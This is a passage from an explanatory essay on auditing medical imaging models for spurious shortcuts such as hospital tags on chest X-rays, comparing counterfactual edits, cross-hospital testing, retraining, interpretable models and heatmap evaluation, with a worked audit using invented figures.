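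The paper calls this comparison "explanation fidelity", but it doesn't measure whether an explanation accurately describes the model. Even if an explanation described the poisoned model perfectly, the model would score badly because it differs from the reference. To use this measure, the reviewer needs a reference model that she already trusts.

Shakhovska and colleagues also argue that, under the theorem's constraints, a buyer who can't see inside a model can't certify that it is free of hidden features. They suggest audits by the vendor or a third party with access to the model's internals. But those constraints apply to someone who only observes predictions on sampled data. A buyer who can choose the inputs can add a tag to one X-ray and see the score rise by 8. The theorem is therefore a reason to inspect the model's internals or test it on inputs that ordinary test data lack.

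### Changing the feature and running the model again

If a reviewer suspects a feature, the most direct check is to change it and see what the model does. Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorem for SHAP, recommend this approach, saying that once users have defined exactly what they want to know, running the model many times can work better than complex attribution methods.

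For a hospital tag, the effect on one X-ray is

Δ(x) = f(x with the tag) − f(x without the tag).

The reviewer computes this for many X-rays and counts how often the tag changes the decision, as the spurious score does. The average of Δ alone isn't enough, because it could be zero if the tag raises some patients' predicted risk and lowers others'. If the tag doesn't change the decision for any of 300 randomly chosen X-rays, she can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than about 1% of decisions on X-rays from the same source.

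Testing a feature with many possible values takes more runs of the model. Suppose a blood measurement affects the prediction only within one twentieth of the range of interest. Trying 20 random values from the range would miss that part 36% of the time. Evenly spaced values would avoid large gaps, but could still miss a narrow change between two neighbouring values.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss effects that depend on a second feature. A model might respond to the tag only on X-rays from portable scanners. Testing the tag on many kinds of X-rays reduces the chance of missing such an effect, but nobody can test every combination.

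Editing an image can introduce features that were absent from the model's training images, such as the sharp edges of a pasted tag or a grey patch over a real one. The reviewer can check for this by adding a meaningless mark of the same size in the same place. If the mark changes as many decisions as the tag does, the model may be reacting to the edit rather than to the hospital the tag identifies.

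This check shows whether the model depends on a feature, but it doesn't show whether the model should. It also works only if the reviewer suspects the feature and can change it. She can paste a tag onto an X-ray, but she can't remove the information about race that networks detected throughout chest X-rays, because nobody knows what it looks like.

### Testing where the spurious link is broken

Testing a model at another hospital can reveal problems the reviewer didn't suspect. If the model depends on a tag, a scanner setting or something nobody has thought of, and the new hospital differs in that respect, the model's accuracy there will usually change. The test also measures how well the model works on patients from elsewhere, which is what the reviewer most wants to know.

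Testing at a new hospital is less useful for finding out why accuracy falls. The cause may be a tag, or the new patients may be older or have milder disease. A good result can also mislead if the new hospital shares the shortcut. If both hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that relies on the scanner type will look good at both. Testing at several hospitals that differ in known ways gives stronger evidence than testing at several similar ones.

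If she suspects a shortcut, she can look for cases where it gives the wrong answer. Suppose that 90% of the X-rays in a test set follow the pattern, with a tag on patients who have pneumonia and no tag on those who don't, and the other 10% break it. A model that reads only the tag will classify 90% of the X-rays correctly but get every exception wrong. Its overall accuracy looks respectable, but its errors on the exceptions show that it relies on the tag rather than the lungs.

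These exceptions are often scarce, so the estimate may be imprecise. They may also be unusual in other ways. Pneumonia patients without a tag, for example, might have milder disease, which would be harder for even a sound model to diagnose. This test is therefore best combined with edited images in which only the tag changes.

### Retraining without the feature

A developer can also remove the suspected feature from the training data, train a new model and compare the two. The comparison shows whether a model can perform well without the feature, but not whether the original model uses it.

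Suppose a tag and an opacity each predict pneumonia perfectly in the training data, and the original model uses only the tag. A model retrained without the tag will learn to use the opacity and will be just as accurate on held-out data. The equal scores therefore don't show that the tag was unimportant to the original model, which would still fail at a hospital with different tags.

If accuracy falls after retraining, the removed feature may have been a shortcut that worked on the held-out data, or it may have carried useful information. Testing both models at a new hospital can help distinguish these possibilities. Khani and Liang showed that deleting one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another, so the retrained model needs its own audit. Training several copies of each model would show how much of the difference in accuracy is due to chance.

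### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. The separation theorem is a good argument for this. If the model is a short linear formula, a reviewer can see a weight of 8 on a hospital tag even if no patient in the test data has the tag. The reviewer doesn't need to suspect the tag or find an X-ray that has one.

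Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI, which is to find patterns in more data than people can handle. Their argument about second programs doesn't apply to these models, because nobody needs a second program to explain a model that is itself a readable formula.

The strength of their objection depends on how much accuracy a readable model gives up. A less accurate model will misdiagnose more patients if doctors simply follow it. But doctors might do better with a slightly less accurate model if they can tell when to overrule it. A readable model may also give up no accuracy. In the pneumonia project, the readable model that Caruana and colleagues built was slightly more accurate than a random forest.

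A simple formula can still be too long to read. The linear Telegram model that Shakhovska and colleagues used has 6,000 features, each a fragment of three to five characters. Anyone can look up an individual weight, but few people would read all 6,000 or recognise a planted cue that the software had split into pieces. A formula with a weight for every pixel of an image would be even less informative. Developers can first convert an X-ray into a few named measurements, but if a neural network does the converting, the reviewer has to trust that network.

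Reading a formula also doesn't show whether its factors will remain good predictors, so the reviewer would still need to test the model elsewhere.

### Scoring plausibility and fidelity separately

Some reviewers will have to assess a heatmap because the product comes with one. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a framework for doing this in medical imaging. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, though the framework isn't the agency's policy. It has four criteria:

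- Consistency: similar images get similar explanations.
- Plausibility: the explanation agrees with what experts have marked.
- Fidelity: the explanation is faithful to the model.
- Usefulness: the explanation helps people do their task better or faster.

A common measure of plausibility is the overlap between the highlighted region and the region that an expert marked:

IoU = area in both regions / area in either region.

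If two regions each cover 100 pixels and share 50, their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Fidelity requires different tests that involve the model. One is to scramble the model's parameters and check that the heatmap changes, since a heatmap that stays the same can't depend on what the model learned. Another is to delete the highlighted region and check that the prediction changes.

Lago and colleagues give an example of why the two scores have to be separate. If a flawed model uses patient information in the background of an image to tell sick patients from healthy ones, a heatmap that highlights the background will have low plausibility and high fidelity. The four possible combinations mean different things to a reviewer:

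| | High fidelity | Low fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High plausibility | The model used what an expert would use | She may approve a bad model |
| Low plausibility | The model may have a bad or unfamiliar reason | She has learned little about the model |

They tried the first three criteria on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They compared two kinds of heatmap. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and measures the effect on the prediction, while Eigen CAM shows the main pattern in the network's internal activity. Ablation CAM was better on both plausibility and fidelity. The heatmaps varied when the researchers changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable.

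The fidelity results need some caution because, as Lago and colleagues acknowledge, deleting part of an image can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to the model's original reasoning. In one of their examples of high fidelity, deleting the highlighted region greatly changed the heatmap but not the prediction. That seems better evidence that the model didn't need the region than that the heatmap was faithful.

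A bigger problem is that the framework tests plausibility before fidelity. Only methods that pass both tests go on to studies with doctors. If the model relies on hospital tags, a method that correctly highlights the tags would fail on plausibility, and reviewers might discard it in favour of one that highlights the lungs. It would be safer to test fidelity first and then treat low plausibility as a warning about the model. The framework also sets no pass marks, so reviewers have to choose and justify their own.

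### An audit of a model that may read hospital tags

Suppose a reviewer is auditing a model that detects pneumonia. The developer trained it on X-rays from hospital A, where 40% of the patients had pneumonia, and hospital B, where 10% did. Hospital C wants to use the model too. The figures are invented.

A few heatmaps highlight the corner with the hospital's tag. Heatmaps sometimes highlight a tag that a model doesn't use, so she writes down, as a hypothesis, that A's tag raises the predicted risk. Before running any tests, she sets two requirements. The share of decisions switched by the tag may exceed the share switched by a meaningless mark by at most five percentage points, and the model must detect at least 85% of pneumonia cases at every hospital that uses it.

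She takes 400 X-rays from hospital B that the model has classified as clear. When she replaces B's tag with A's, the model's prediction changes to pneumonia for 88 of them (22%). When she replaces B's tag with a meaningless mark of the same size, the prediction changes for 8 (2%). The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four, so the model fails the first requirement.

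She then checks how much this matters for real patients. She runs the model on 1,000 held-out X-rays, first with the tags visible and then with the tags covered:

| Patients | X-rays | Correct with tags visible | Correct with tags covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, pneumonia | 200 | 190 (95%) | 176 (88%) |
| A, no pneumonia | 300 | 240 (80%) | 261 (87%) |
| B, pneumonia | 50 | 35 (70%) | 42 (84%) |
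| B, no pneumonia | 450 | 441 (98%) | 414 (92%) |
| All | 1,000 | 906 (90.6%) | 893 (89.3%) |

Covering the tags lowers overall accuracy slightly, because the tag helps predict pneumonia at these two hospitals. But it helps the patients whose hospital tag points to the wrong diagnosis. The model misses 15 of the 50 pneumonia cases at hospital B with the tags visible, and 8 with them covered. If she had only compared the groups, she might have thought that B's pneumonia cases were milder and harder to detect. But the patients are the same whether or not the tags are covered, so milder cases can't explain the improvement.

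The developer covers the tags in the training images and trains a new model. She repeats the tests and adds X-rays from hospital C:

| Check | Original model | Retrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions switched by A's tag | 22% | 2% |
| Decisions switched by a meaningless mark | 2% | 2% |
| Accuracy at A and B | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| Pneumonia cases detected at A | 95% | 88% |
| Pneumonia cases detected at B | 70% | 86% |
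| Pneumonia cases detected at C | 71% | 78% |

She rejects the original model for all three hospitals, although it is more accurate overall. The retrained model meets both requirements at A and B. The estimate for B is based on only 50 cases of pneumonia, so she approves a trial in which doctors read each X-ray before they see the model's answer.

She doesn't approve the retrained model for hospital C. It no longer responds to A's tag, and its heatmaps at C might highlight the lungs in every case, but it misses 22% of the patients with pneumonia there. She doesn't know why. The scanners at C may produce darker images, or the patients may come in at an earlier stage of the disease. She asks the developer to collect labelled X-rays from C and find out why.

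Her approval for A and B also requires either hospital to repeat the checks if it buys a new type of scanner, because the new images will differ in features that never varied in her test data.
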